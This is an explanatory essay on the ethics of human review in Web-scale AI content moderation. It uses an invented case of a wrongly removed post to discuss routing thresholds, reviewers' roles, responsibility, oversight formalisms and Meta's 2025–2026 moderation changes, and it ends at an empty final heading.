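# Ethics of Web-scale artificial intelligence that keeps humans in the loop

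## How people and AI share decisions on the Web

A Web-scale system makes or shapes decisions about so many people or items online that its staff cannot examine each one. Social networks, search engines, marketplaces and payment services all run such systems. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it acts on millions of pieces of content every day. AI models do most of the sorting, and at certain points the system hands a case to a person, who may be an employee, a contractor, a volunteer or the user. A human in the loop is a person whose input is part of how the system reaches or carries out a decision. Most of the ethical questions concern what that person can know about the case, what she can change, and who should answer for the decision when it is wrong.

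### One post, from rule to appeal

In an invented case, a baker named Ivana receives a message from a stranger that calls her by an ethnic slur and tells her to leave town. She posts a screenshot of it on a large social network with the caption "This came today. We open at seven, as usual." Her customers understand what she is doing, but the network removes the post as hate speech. The network and all the numbers in this story are also invented, but what happens to her post follows Meta's published descriptions of its own process.

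A moderation decision starts years earlier, when a policy writer at the company bans ethnic slurs but makes an exception for people who quote a slur to condemn it. She decides what the rule covers and how to word it. Labellers then mark thousands of old posts as violations or not, deciding how the rule applies to each one. If hardly any of these posts are screenshots that victims published, or if hurried labellers mark those screenshots as violations, the exception will be in the rulebook but mostly missing from the data, and nobody may notice.

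Engineers train a model on the labelled posts by adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. At Meta, two groups share this work, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). The AI teams build general models that process text or recognise what is in a photo, and the "integrity" teams build on these to make narrower models that predict, for instance, whether a post is hate speech. The engineers decide which examples to use and when the model is good enough to release.

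When Ivana posts her screenshot, the model gives it a score of 0.83, which reflects how closely it resembles posts that labellers marked as violations. Separate software turns the score into an action, which at Meta can mean deleting the post, demoting it or sending it to a review team. A manager on the integrity team has chosen the thresholds for these actions. The software deletes posts that score above 0.95, leaves those below 0.60 alone, and sends the rest to a person. The rules that determine whether a system settles a case itself or sends it to a person are called its routing. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the same pattern, in which software may remove a post when a violation is nearly certain and puts less certain cases in line for review.

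The post then goes to a reviewer, a person who examines cases the system has selected and decides or recommends what to do. This reviewer, whom we'll call Joseph, works for a contractor in another country. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer gets a queue of posts to judge one by one. The company sends harder cases to people with the right language and subject knowledge, and it sometimes adds background, for instance on a slur that members of a group have reclaimed. Software also ranks the cases, and Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* lists terrorism, suicide and violating posts that are spreading fast among those that come first. Joseph sees a slur and a caption that doesn't explicitly condemn anything. He could pass the case to someone with more authority, but he clicks "remove". He makes the final decision, but he didn't choose the rule, the order of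 the queue or what appeared on his screen.

The software takes the post down and sends Ivana a notice. Joseph's decision is a false positive, an innocent case treated as a violation. The opposite error, a violation treated as innocent, is a false negative. Meta says its technology can learn from each human decision, so unless somebody corrects Joseph's, it may become another training example in which a screenshot like Ivana's counts as hate speech.

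Ivana appeals and explains what the screenshot was for, which is the first time anyone in the process hears from her. A second reviewer reads the explanation and restores the post four days after it was removed. On a real platform, a person might not review her appeal. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Users can also appeal the removal of a single post, but Meta does not promise that a person will decide those appeals.

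### In, on and out of the loop

Joseph was in the loop for Ivana's post because his click removed it. If the score had been 0.97, the software would have deleted the post by itself, and humans would have been out of the loop. Someone might still have been on the loop, which means watching a system that runs by itself and being able to step in or stop it. An engineer who sees removals double overnight and switches the model off is on the loop, though she may never look at a post. In debates about autonomous weapons, which use the same terms, a person in the loop has to start the attack, while a person on the loop can call it off.

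These labels fit particular decisions much better than whole companies. Meta writes that its experts set the policies, train the models, check their performance and handle the decisions with the highest stakes. All of that can be true even if no person ever looks at Ivana's post. Machine-learning engineers add to the confusion because they often use "human in the loop" for the people who help build a model, including labellers. Even when a company has someone check a model's score before removing a post, its reasons may range from catching errors to reassuring the public.

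### Where the arrangement came from

Joseph's queue follows an earlier practice called human computation, in which people do the parts of a computation that machines cannot. Quinn and Bederson's 2011 survey, *Human Computation*, traces the modern use of the term to computer scientist Luis von Ahn's 2005 doctoral thesis. In a NeurIPS conference abstract, also titled *Human Computation*, von Ahn compared people's brains to networked computer chips, each doing a small part of a huge calculation.

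Quinn and Bederson compared existing definitions and found two common features: the problem is one that computers might someday solve, and the system directs what people do. In their view, editing Wikipedia doesn't qualify, because contributors choose which articles to write. Joseph's job does qualify, because the software picks his next case and his employer's client would gladly give the task to a machine.

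heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta. The company expects them to handle 90% of tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The models learned partly from human reviewers' earlier decisions on appeals. A careful decision on an appeal like Ivana's can therefore help her, but it can also help train models to replace human reviewers.

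Web science, the academic study of the Web and its social effects, gives a more positive account of how people and machines work together. In 1999 Tim Berners-Lee, the Web's inventor, imagined "social machines", in which people do the creative work and the machine does the administration. O'Hara, Contractor and colleagues (2013), in *Web Science*, give reCAPTCHA as a small example. A website asks a visitor to type two distorted words to prove that she is human. The system already knows one of the words, and the other comes from an old book that scanning software could not read correctly. If the visitor gets the known word right, the system treats her answer to the other as a plausible reading and compares it with other visitors' answers until they agree. Before reCAPTCHA, people were already spending about half a million hours a day on such puzzles, but their answers were used only to give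 them access to websites.

O'Hara and colleagues distinguish social machines from human computation by their purpose. Human computation uses people to fill gaps in what computers can do, whereas in many social machines the computers help a group of people achieve something the group wants. A social network is plausibly both. Ivana and her customers use it for their own purposes, while Joseph works inside it as a component. But the two roles can overlap. In *Human Collaboration Reshaped*, Bogner, Bry and colleagues describe human computation systems as algorithms with "humans in the loop", and they include ordinary users among those humans. People contribute data whenever they "like" or forward a story, often without thinking of it as a contribution, and the algorithms that use this data may end up controlling their dealings with each other more than they would wish.

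### Responsibility, accountability, liability and blame

A person is morally responsible for something if it is fitting to praise or blame her for it. Philosophers disagree about what this requires, but most accounts include control and knowledge. Control matters because it makes little sense to blame a person for an outcome she could not have influenced. The knowledge condition requires that she could have foreseen, at least roughly, what her action might lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists freedom to choose as a further condition, which excuses people who acted under coercion.

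Joseph had control over Ivana's post and no other, and he knew little about it. The manager who chose the thresholds influenced every post on the network, and he knew that some removals would be mistakes, but not which ones. That may be enough knowledge to make him responsible for what happened to Ivana. I think it would be too hasty to excuse him because he had never heard of her.

A grocer who knowingly sells spoiled meat is not excused by not knowing which customers would fall ill. Joseph's ignorance is a better excuse because nobody gave him a way to find out who Ivana was, but it is a weaker one if he had doubts and could have escalated the case.

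Accountability means having to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm. The people who get blamed for harm may or may not deserve it.

A small change to the story shows how moral responsibility, accountability, liability and blame can fall on different people or organizations. Suppose that before an election the manager lowers the threshold for automatic deletion from 0.95 to 0.80, even though a test has shown him that this will catch many people who quote abuse in order to condemn it. A month later he leaves the company. Ivana's post, which scored 0.83, is deleted along with thousands like it. The manager bears much of the moral responsibility because he controlled the threshold and knew what lowering it would do. His successor is accountable because a regulator summons her, and she has to explain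 the setting and why she kept it. The company is liable if the law gives Ivana a claim. Ivana's customers blame "the moderators", people like Joseph, who this time never saw the post. The scholar Madeleine Clare Elish, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system he barely controls.

The same entry describes an argument by Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote about computing and accountability in the 1990s, that liability can obstruct accountability. Once a court has found someone to pay, the others no longer have to answer for the harm, and everyone has a reason to look for excuses beforehand. She understands accountability as applying to everyone connected with the outcome. If Ivana were paid, the policy writer, the labellers and the engineers would no longer have to explain what they did.

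### What scale changes

A newspaper editor who rejects a reader's letter can be as wrong as Joseph, but she has usually read the letter and can call the reader. Meta's *Detecting violations* reports over 15,000 reviewers, a figure that may predate the cuts of 2026. Suppose Ivana's network has 15,000 reviewers, each working eight hours a day, and three million cases reach them daily. Each reviewer then gets 200 cases a day, which leaves 2.4 minutes per case with no breaks. If the number of cases doubles and the staff stays the same, the time falls to 72 seconds, unless the company changes its thresholds so that fewer cases reach a person. Even a careful reviewer would not have time to call the bakery.

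Scale also increases the number of people a single choice can harm. If Joseph gets one case in twenty wrong, he makes ten mistakes a day. If the manager's new threshold deletes an extra 400,000 posts a day and one in twenty of those breaks no rule, the error rate is the same as Joseph's, but the threshold wrongly deletes 20,000 posts a day until somebody notices. The mistakes are also more alike, because the software repeats the same error on similar posts, whereas some of Joseph's colleagues would have left Ivana's post up. Meta acknowledges that technology set too aggressively will remove millions of posts that break no rule.

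*Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes a statement from the Guardian in which Meta says that its newer AI systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10 percent more violations. Both figures come from Meta's own tests and are relative, with no count of the people affected. If "13 percent fewer mistakes" means fewer per decision, making about 15 percent more decisions would bring the total number of mistakes back to its earlier level. According to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, a Meta employee similarly told the Guardian that automated systems work much faster than people, so their mistakes can occur on a much larger scale.

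The people who design an automated decision system fix in advance how it will decide, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they rarely see the effects of those decisions, which may come years later. This distance can weaken a person's sense of responsibility and grasp of what is at stake. O'Hara and colleagues add that designers build with local interests and assumptions in mind, and that nobody should expect those assumptions to hold across hundreds of millions of users. Ivana's customers could understand her post without a policy on quoted slurs because they knew her.

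The work is also spread over firms and countries. Meta has paid moderators from companies such as Accenture and used contractors in Kenya, though Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that it plans to rely less on outside vendors. A question about Ivana's post may therefore have to go from her country to the platform's head office, then to a contractor elsewhere, and back. Cutting out the contractors removes a step but doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. Meta rejects the claim that its moderation is dysfunctional and points to its appeals. But Dupré writes that one employee told the Guardian of repeatedly trying to raise an issue with certain teams before discovering that they no longer existed.

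## What the human is there to do, and how much the human can change

Ivana's network keeps Joseph, though it could save the cost of his job by letting its software decide every case. Whether he does the job well depends on what the job is for. If the company wants him to catch the model's mistakes, it should count how many he catches. If it only wants to tell newspapers that people review its removals, he only needs to be present.

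In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what they want that person to do. The three American law professors list nine roles, and one person can fill several at once. Their examples come mostly from hospitals, courts and vehicles. Of the Web examples below, the "I Am Not A Robot" box and the customer-service employee are theirs, and the rest are invented.

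### Nine roles for one person

The reviewer's most obvious role is to correct the system. She corrects a plain error when the model has mistaken the name of a village for a slur. She corrects for context when the slur is there but the person quoting it is its target, as in Ivana's post. She can also correct a bias, for instance when she notices that the model flags one dialect far more often than another.

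A person in a resilience role takes over when the automation breaks. If a faulty update makes a moderation model score every photo of dough as nudity, an engineer switches the model off and reviewers work through the queue by hand.

Someone in a justificatory role gives reasons for decisions. When a marketplace closes a shop, an employee tells the owner which listings broke which rule, so the owner can accept or contest the decision. If the employee doesn't know why the software picked that shop, she can only make up a plausible reason afterwards. Even a made-up reason may placate the owner. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate when AI played a larger part in them.

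The dignitary role rests on the idea that it is disrespectful to let a machine make an important decision about a person. Suppose a widow asks a social network to keep her late husband's account open. On the strong version of the argument, a human should decide even if software would give the same answer. On the weaker version, the human matters because they can listen to the widow and take account of what she says. Crootof and colleagues find the weaker version easier to accept. It also demands more of the company, since an employee who clicks through such requests without reading them would satisfy the strong version at most.

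In an accountability role, the person is there to answer for the result. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) offers a hopeful version, in which people trust a system more because somebody would bear the consequences of its mistakes and so has a reason to prevent them. But a payment company might make a compliance officer responsible for every account freeze even though its software freezes accounts before she sees them. Crootof and colleagues would call her a "liability sponge", a term they take from Elish and Tim Hwang for someone who absorbs legal and moral liability.

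The remaining roles have less to do with the quality of the decision:

- A stand-in shows that the company has done something about a worry. A dating site might advertise that "our team looks at every report", whether or not the looking changes anything. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are there for this reason.
- A person in a friction role slows the system down. The "I Am Not A Robot" box gives this role to the user, who has to act before a transaction can go through, which keeps out software that would otherwise complete thousands of them.
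- A "warm body" is there to keep a job. A moderators' union might win a rule that one of its members must confirm every closed account.
- In an interface role, a person helps others use the system. A customer-service employee types a caller's problem into specialised software and translates the answer into ordinary language. She may have no influence on the answer, so the caller can easily overestimate her part in it.

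Each role requires different powers. To correct errors, a person must be able to change the result. To justify a decision, she needs to know how the system reached it, but she doesn't need to be able to change it. A liability sponge needs no power. A company can therefore truthfully say it has a human in the loop even if that person has none of the powers its users imagine.

The roles can also conflict. Suppose people get six appeals in a hundred wrong and the software gets four wrong. If the network lets a person decide every appeal for the sake of dignity, it will make two more mistakes per hundred. Crootof and colleagues consider such a trade debatable when the aim is dignity and probably a bad one when the aim is to have someone to blame. Friction conflicts with correction whenever delay does harm, because a threat stays online while a careful reviewer thinks about it. Accountability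 can distort correction too. If the network blames Joseph for every harmful post he leaves up and never for a harmless one he removes, he'll soon learn to favor removal.

The warm-body role causes trouble mainly when people disguise it. If the moderators' union says that its members are there to catch errors, the company may reply that a better model would catch more of them. Nobody then discusses the union's real argument, which is that its members need the work.

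*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes another conflict, between doing a job inside a process and overseeing that process. Joseph's click is a step in the removal of posts. The network may also expect him to notice that its model keeps failing on quoted slurs, but he would have to stop clearing his queue to look for a pattern. After months of seeing slurs highlighted in red, he may also have started to judge posts much as the model scores them, which would make him a poor check on it.

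Some companies have a reason to keep humans out of the loop. Crootof and colleagues cite a digital-rights group's claim that YouTube automates copyright removals partly because people would expect a human reviewer to analyse fair use properly. Fair use is the exception in American copyright law for purposes such as criticism and parody, and analysing it is expensive.

### The MABA-MABA trap

In 1951 Paul Fitts gave the designers of air traffic control a list of what humans do better and what machines do better. He put routine, repetitive work under machines and improvising under humans. Engineers came to call such lists "MABA-MABA", for "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

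Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the mistake of assuming that people and software each keep their strengths when they work together. They accept that lists of these strengths contain some truth. But a lawmaker who reads one may reason that, because people are good at context, adding a person to software that is fast and consistent but bad at context will produce a system with all three strengths.

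Ivana's network shows how a system that combines people and software can lose the strengths of both. The software fills Joseph's queue so fast that he has hardly any chance to use his sense of context. The software's consistency is also lost when it sends identical screenshots to two reviewers and only one removes hers.

Working with a machine also changes the person. Crootof and colleagues mention the tendency to defer to the machine too much, which researchers call automation bias, and the loss of skills that people no longer practise. It also seems odd to ask a person to check a system that the company bought because it makes fewer mistakes than she does.

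Their account of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows why looking only at the person can mislead. An instrument wrongly showed that a valve was closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. The staff then took steps that uncovered the core, so the partial meltdown looked like human error. Joseph's screen has a similar gap, since it doesn't show that the slur was aimed at Ivana.

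Adding a person can still help. Michigan once used software called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud, and an audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when nobody reviewed them, compared with 44% when a person did. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the reviewers may not explain the whole difference, but these figures are no reason to do without them. An error rate of 44% is still too high, though. For some years, teams of a human and a chess program beat both humans and programs playing alone, so a combination can be better than either of its parts. For that reason, Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole system instead of just adding a person to it.

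### Three degrees of influence

Crootof and colleagues explain why someone might want a person in the loop. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) try to specify exactly how much that person can change. They use a concept from the theory of computation called the oracle machine, an imaginary computer that follows a fixed program but can stop at certain points, write down a question and receive an answer from an outside source, the oracle. In their account, the company's procedure is the program and the human is the oracle.

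A question to the human counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different final results. Suppose a website asks a departing user why she is leaving, offers five reasons and closes her account whichever she picks. That query isn't real, because every answer leads to the same result. Chiodo and colleagues also let the human call an emergency stop, but this doesn't make a query real, because it ends the process without a result.

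In *trivial monitoring*, the machine sends the human no real queries. The human can only stop the process, so the result for a case *x* is either the machine's output, *m(x)*, or nothing. In *endpoint action*, the machine prepares the case, sends the human one real query and adopts the answer. The result is *h(m(x))*, where *h* is the human's judgment. In *involved interaction*, the machine uses each answer to work out its next query, with no limit on the number of queries fixed in advance. Computer scientists call the endpoint pattern a many-one reduction and the involved pattern a Turing reduction.

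The same task can take any of these forms. In the last row of the table, Ivana uses a chatbot to write her appeal.

| Task | Trivial monitoring | Endpoint action | Involved interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a post | The software is about to delete the post, and the reviewer can only stop it. | The reviewer chooses between deleting the post, adding a warning and leaving it alone. | The software asks who wrote the slur, searches for the sender, shows the reviewer what it found and asks again. |
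| Deciding an appeal | The software has written a rejection, and the reviewer can only keep it from going out. | The reviewer reads the explanation and either restores the post or rejects the appeal. | The reviewer asks for the original message, and what the software finds raises a further question. |
| Working with a chatbot | Ivana gets one draft and can use it or throw it away. | She gets four drafts and picks one. | She corrects a draft, the chatbot rewrites it, and they continue until she likes it. |

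A long form doesn't count as involved interaction. If the software always asks the same twenty yes-or-no questions, it could in theory show every combination of answers at once and let the reviewer pick one. The two procedures are equivalent for an abstract oracle, but a human reviewer would have to choose from 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations. Chiodo and colleagues therefore warn that designers cannot work out from the mathematics how to design a system for people.

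They favour involved interaction where the stakes are high, because it lets the person bring in her own values, notice a problem before the machine has finished and see some of the steps in between. They want the law to require at least endpoint action in high-stakes cases. They admit that involved interaction makes it harder to work out afterwards whose contribution led to the result. It also takes more resources. A network with three million cases a day can't hold a conversation about each one, so involved interaction may be realistic for closing a business's account but hardly for every doubtful comment.

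The rule about emergency stops fits a social network badly. If Joseph prevents a deletion, Ivana's post stays up and her customers can read it, which is a result for her. An engineer could describe Joseph's "leave up" button as an answer, which would make his job endpoint action, or as a stop, which would make it trivial monitoring, but the result for Ivana would be the same. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the power to stop a system may be crucial for safety, so "trivial" describes the person's part in the computation and implies little about how much that person's decision matters.

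Baum and Laux instead draw the line according to what happens if the person does nothing. If the software can't delete a post until Joseph approves, he is a "gate", which puts him in the loop even if he approves everything. If the software deletes the post unless he objects within an hour, he is a "switch", which puts him on the loop. Chiodo and colleagues would call both arrangements trivial monitoring if he can only allow or stop the deletion. The difference is large for Ivana, because when Joseph is ill, her post stays up if he is a gate and comes down if he is a switch.

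### Five ways to fail

Chiodo and colleagues also sort the failures of such systems into five classes, from purely technical to social. The Web examples here are again invented.

The AI components may fail, for instance when teenagers start using a bread emoji as an insult and the model begins to flag bakery menus. The workflow may fail, as when a marketplace's software closes a shop and refunds its customers at midnight, but the employee who could have objected isn't told until nine. The interface between human and machine may also fail. For example, Joseph's screen might crop Ivana's screenshot so that he sees the slur but not the order to leave town. The person may fail, as when a tired reviewer who has just removed forty spam posts in a row removes a recipe by mistake. Outside circumstances can also cause failures. A country might require networks to act on reports within an hour, even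 at night, when the only reviewer who reads the language is asleep.

The classes overlap. The tired reviewer made the mistake, but somebody else set the length of her shift. Chiodo and colleagues argue that what others call human error usually results from poor integration of people and machines, and one of their cases is the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris. The alarm system, which used no AI, sent the monitoring office the word "fire" without an exact location. The employee on duty was on his third day and working without supervision. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and more than half an hour passed before anyone called the fire brigade. One could blame the guard, but he would have been less likely to search the wrong building if the alarm had given the fire's exact location.

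Chiodo and colleagues expect different failures in different arrangements. A person who can only stop the process may get bored, trust the machine too much or lack the courage to intervene. In endpoint action, the outcome depends so heavily on one answer that a confusing screen can ruin it. In involved interaction, fatigue builds up, and a long exchange may make the person seem influential even when their answers hardly affect the result. This is plausible, but it is reasoning supported by a few cases, and they do not measure how often each failure occurs.

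### Power without time

Suppose Joseph would need ten minutes to find out that Ivana was the target of the slur, because he would have to open her earlier posts and read her neighbours' replies. At 200 cases a day, he has 2.4 minutes for each. He can still click "remove" or "leave up", and the software will carry out his choice, so he answers a real query under Chiodo and colleagues' definition, as he would even if he had only four seconds. In the theory of computation an oracle answers instantly, so the definition leaves out the time a person needs.

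Chiodo and colleagues do have an answer. Their list of workflow failures includes insufficient reaction time, and they say that nobody should use the three types without the list. One of their cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its system first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, which is about the minimum time a person needs to react. The driver had been looking down, so the late warning doesn't fully explain the crash, but by then braking could have done very little. The three types are therefore best understood as upper limits on what a person can change.

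Chiodo and colleagues don't always keep to their own definition, though. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA, which a lender had relied on heavily. A person at the lender seemed to make the final decision, as in endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues call it trivial monitoring because that person considered only the score, and software could easily have done the same. But the person could presumably have approved a loan despite a bad score, which would make the query real. Elsewhere Chiodo and colleagues say that even asking a human "What is 1+1?" can be a real query.

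There seem to be two tests in use, one for whether the person's answer can change the result and one for whether the person contributes anything the machine couldn't. The second is closer to what most people mean by human review, but it is harder to apply, because a diagram of the system shows which buttons the person has but not whether they read a caption.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently, for example because she has too little time, evidence or authority. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) quotes Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, which are causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Joseph has causal power and, let's assume, good intentions. But his lack of time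 deprives him of knowledge, and by the end of a long shift it may weaken his self-control as well.

When reviewers run short of time, the effect on users depends partly on what happens to the cases nobody reviews. Suppose Joseph can judge only 120 of his 200 cases properly. If the software needs his approval to delete a post, the other 80 stay up, and some of them may be real threats. If it deletes posts unless he objects, those 80 come down, and Ivana's may be among them. He could also get through all 200 by agreeing with the model whenever he is in a hurry, and the network's figures would still show that a person had reviewed every case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approval of each decision tends to turn into this kind of rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

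## Deciding which cases reach a person

Joseph would have less reason to rubber-stamp if he got fewer cases. The network could halve his queue by moving its thresholds, but the software would then decide the other half itself, deleting some posts and leaving the rest online. Whoever sets the thresholds decides whose posts get a human decision, usually before anyone has written them.

### From score to queue

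Ivana's post scored 0.83. That score can be read as an 83% chance that the post broke the rule only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 83% of all posts with that score are violations. Engineers can check this by asking people to judge a sample of posts at each score. But a model can be calibrated overall and still be far off for one kind of post. Among screenshots that victims publish, perhaps only one in five with a score of 0.83 breaks the rule.

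The software then compares the score with the thresholds. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes how platforms handle other kinds of material. When AI detects child sexual abuse material, platforms are likely to remove it immediately and share a digital fingerprint of it so that other platforms can recognise copies. A model that detects graphic images can put a warning screen over a photo without a person's approval.

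Posts between the two thresholds join a queue, and their order matters because reviewers may never reach the end. Suppose a network ranks posts by the number of harmful views expected during an hour's delay. A post with a 90% chance of being a violation and 100 views an hour has 90 expected harmful views. One with a 30% chance and 10,000 views an hour has 3,000, so it goes first even though it probably breaks no rules. A threat that only its target will read goes to the back unless the ranking also gives weight to severity.

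Some cases never reach a person. In March 2020, when Facebook was short of moderators, it warned that AI would sort more user reports and that no human would look at some of the reported posts. Three years later, Facebook still wasn't fully reviewing everything users reported, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023).

### When a review is worth its cost

Assume for now that reviewers never make mistakes. If *p* is the probability that a post is a violation, leaving it up has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a false negative. Deleting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false positive. Sending it to a person costs only the review. A person should therefore see the post when both of these hold:

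*p* × (cost of a false negative) > cost of review

(1 − *p*) × (cost of a false positive) > cost of review

Suppose the network assigns a loss of 10 to a missed violation, 4 to a wrongful deletion and 1 to a review. Let *p* be the probability that a post is a violation. Reviewing the post has a lower expected loss than leaving it up if *p* is above 0.10, and a lower expected loss than deleting it if *p* is below 0.75, so posts between those values go to a person. If the loss from a review is 2, the range narrows to between 0.20 and 0.50. If that loss is more than about 2.86, no post meets both conditions and the network stops sending posts to people.

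Real reviewers make mistakes, which makes their work less valuable in this calculation. If they got one case in ten wrong, the range from 0.10 to 0.75 would shrink to about 0.15 to 0.57.

The cost of a review might double because reviewers won a pay rise or because the company gave them more time per case. Many users would then lose their chance of a human decision, even though nobody at the network had changed their mind about free speech or safety. A manager who wants to treat reviewers better may therefore send them fewer of the cases where they could help.

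The same calculation can show how bad each kind of error is assumed to be, given the thresholds. Ivana's network deletes posts above 0.95 and leaves those below 0.60 alone. If its scores are calibrated, these thresholds make sense when a wrongful deletion is 20 times as bad as the cost of a review and a missed violation is about 1.7 times as bad. They therefore imply that a wrongful deletion is twelve times as bad as leaving hate speech online. When the manager lowers the upper threshold to 0.80 before the election, the implied figure for a wrongful deletion falls from 20 to 5. He is giving the silencing of someone like Ivana a quarter of its previous weight, though he may think of the change as a technical adjustment.

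Joseph can't see that choice. His screen shows a post and some buttons, but not how much weight the network gives each kind of mistake. After the manager's change, he would notice at most a shorter queue.

These losses also fall on different people. The company pays for the review, Ivana loses her post, and the target of a missed threat has to read it. A company that counted only its own losses might enter advertising revenue and fines instead of the harm to users. The thresholds a company sets imply numbers for these harms, even if it refuses to choose any because it objects to putting a number on such things. If the company writes the numbers down, other people can at least dispute them.

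A stronger objection is that the rule sends only doubtful cases to reviewers, so an innocent person whose post looks obviously guilty gets no review. Of every 100 posts that score 0.97, three are innocent. Finding those three would take 100 reviews, and if a wrongful deletion is as bad as 20 reviews, it would prevent harm equal to only 60. Under the rule, the network therefore deletes all 100. The three innocent people may find this unfair even if they accept the arithmetic, because each of them needs a reviewer at least as much as Ivana does.

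### A day with 100 million posts

Suppose people publish 100 million posts a day on a larger network, and 0.5% of them, or 500,000, break a rule. Its engineers can choose between two settings for the model. The broad setting catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent posts. The narrow setting catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.1%. Every flagged post goes to a human reviewer. Each reviewer spends one minute on a case and reviews for six hours a day.

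| | Broad setting | Narrow setting |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 450,000 | 350,000 |
| Violations missed | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Innocent posts flagged | 995,000 | 99,500 |
| Total flags | 1,445,000 | 449,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 78% |
| Reviewers needed | 4,014 | 1,249 |

Innocent posts outnumber violations by 199 to 1, so a false positive rate of 1% flags almost twice as many innocent posts as there are violations on the network. That's why more than two thirds of the flags are wrong under the broad setting, even though the model catches nearly every violation.

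The broad setting catches 100,000 more violations and produces 995,500 more flags, so each additional violation takes about ten minutes of a reviewer's time. That seems reasonable for stopping a death threat but would be hard to justify for a mild insult. If every case took ten minutes, as Ivana's would have, the broad setting would need more than 40,000 reviewers. If the network used the broad setting with only the narrow setting's 1,249 reviewers, they would have about 19 seconds per case.

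If the network deleted all flagged posts without human review, it would wrongly delete 995,000 posts a day under the broad setting and 99,500 under the narrow one. A company that cuts its review staff therefore has a good reason to choose a narrower setting too, and its users then see more violations because the model misses more.

A single accuracy figure can hide all of this. Kayyali notes that people use the word "accuracy" loosely for several measures, although in machine learning it means the share of all decisions that were correct. By that definition, the broad setting is 98.96% accurate and the narrow one 99.75%. A model that never flags anything would be 99.5% accurate, because 99.5% of posts are innocent. It is more useful here to measure recall, the share of violations that the model catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are right.

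### Meta asks its filters for more confidence

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content". In the routing rule, this raises the upper threshold and so gives more weight to avoiding wrongful removals. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who explained the change by saying that scanning for every kind of violation had led to too many mistakes.

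Meta also stopped looking automatically for less serious violations and began to wait for users to report them. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* suggests that this dull-sounding change might be the most important one Meta announced that day. It means that users help decide which cases reach a reviewer. Ivana can report a stranger who insults her under her own post, but if he insults her in a group whose members all agree with him, probably nobody will report it, and no reviewer will see it, however good the model is.

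Language models also began to help decide which posts reach human reviewers. Meta said in January that it had started using them for a second assessment of some posts before acting. According to EMARKETER, it also uses them to remove posts from the review queue when it is confident they break no rules. This lets reviewers spend their time on more likely violations, but a harmful post can also drop out of the queue if a model misclassifies it with high confidence.

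Later that year, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the company's precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also reports the mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything people posted, a much smaller percentage of a very large total, since people posted hundreds of billions of items in those three months. If the total was 200 billion, Meta wrongly removed fewer than 200 million items, or at most about 2.2 million a day.

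Precision doesn't measure how many violations a system misses, and a company could raise it by removing only the most blatant posts. To track misses, Meta relies on prevalence, its estimate of how common violating content is on its platforms. It says prevalence stayed about the same in most areas, which would mean the higher thresholds did little harm. But prevalence rose for nudity and violent content on both platforms, and for bullying and harassment on Facebook. Meta attributes this largely to changes in reviewers' training and workflow, which affected how they labelled the samples. This explanation is plausible, but it means the measured amount of harmful content depends partly on how the company teaches people to label it.

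Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that AI tools will help to estimate prevalence in future reports. If those tools and the enforcement models both miss a new slur, posts containing it will stay online and be left out of the estimate.

The same report mentions a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled false positives for what Meta calls "a very brief period". It doesn't give the length of that period or the number of posts. On the invented network, doubling the narrow setting's false positives for one day would send another 99,500 innocent posts to reviewers, or delete them if there were no reviewers.

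An independent review suggests that platforms miss a good deal of hate speech. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms under EU law, reviewed 1,400 decisions by several platforms to leave up posts reported as hate speech. It overturned 70% of them, according to Euronews (2026). Because the review covered only decisions that people had cared enough to dispute, 70% is not the error rate for everything the platforms leave up, but it does mean that many of these complaints were justified.

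### Language models take over the queue

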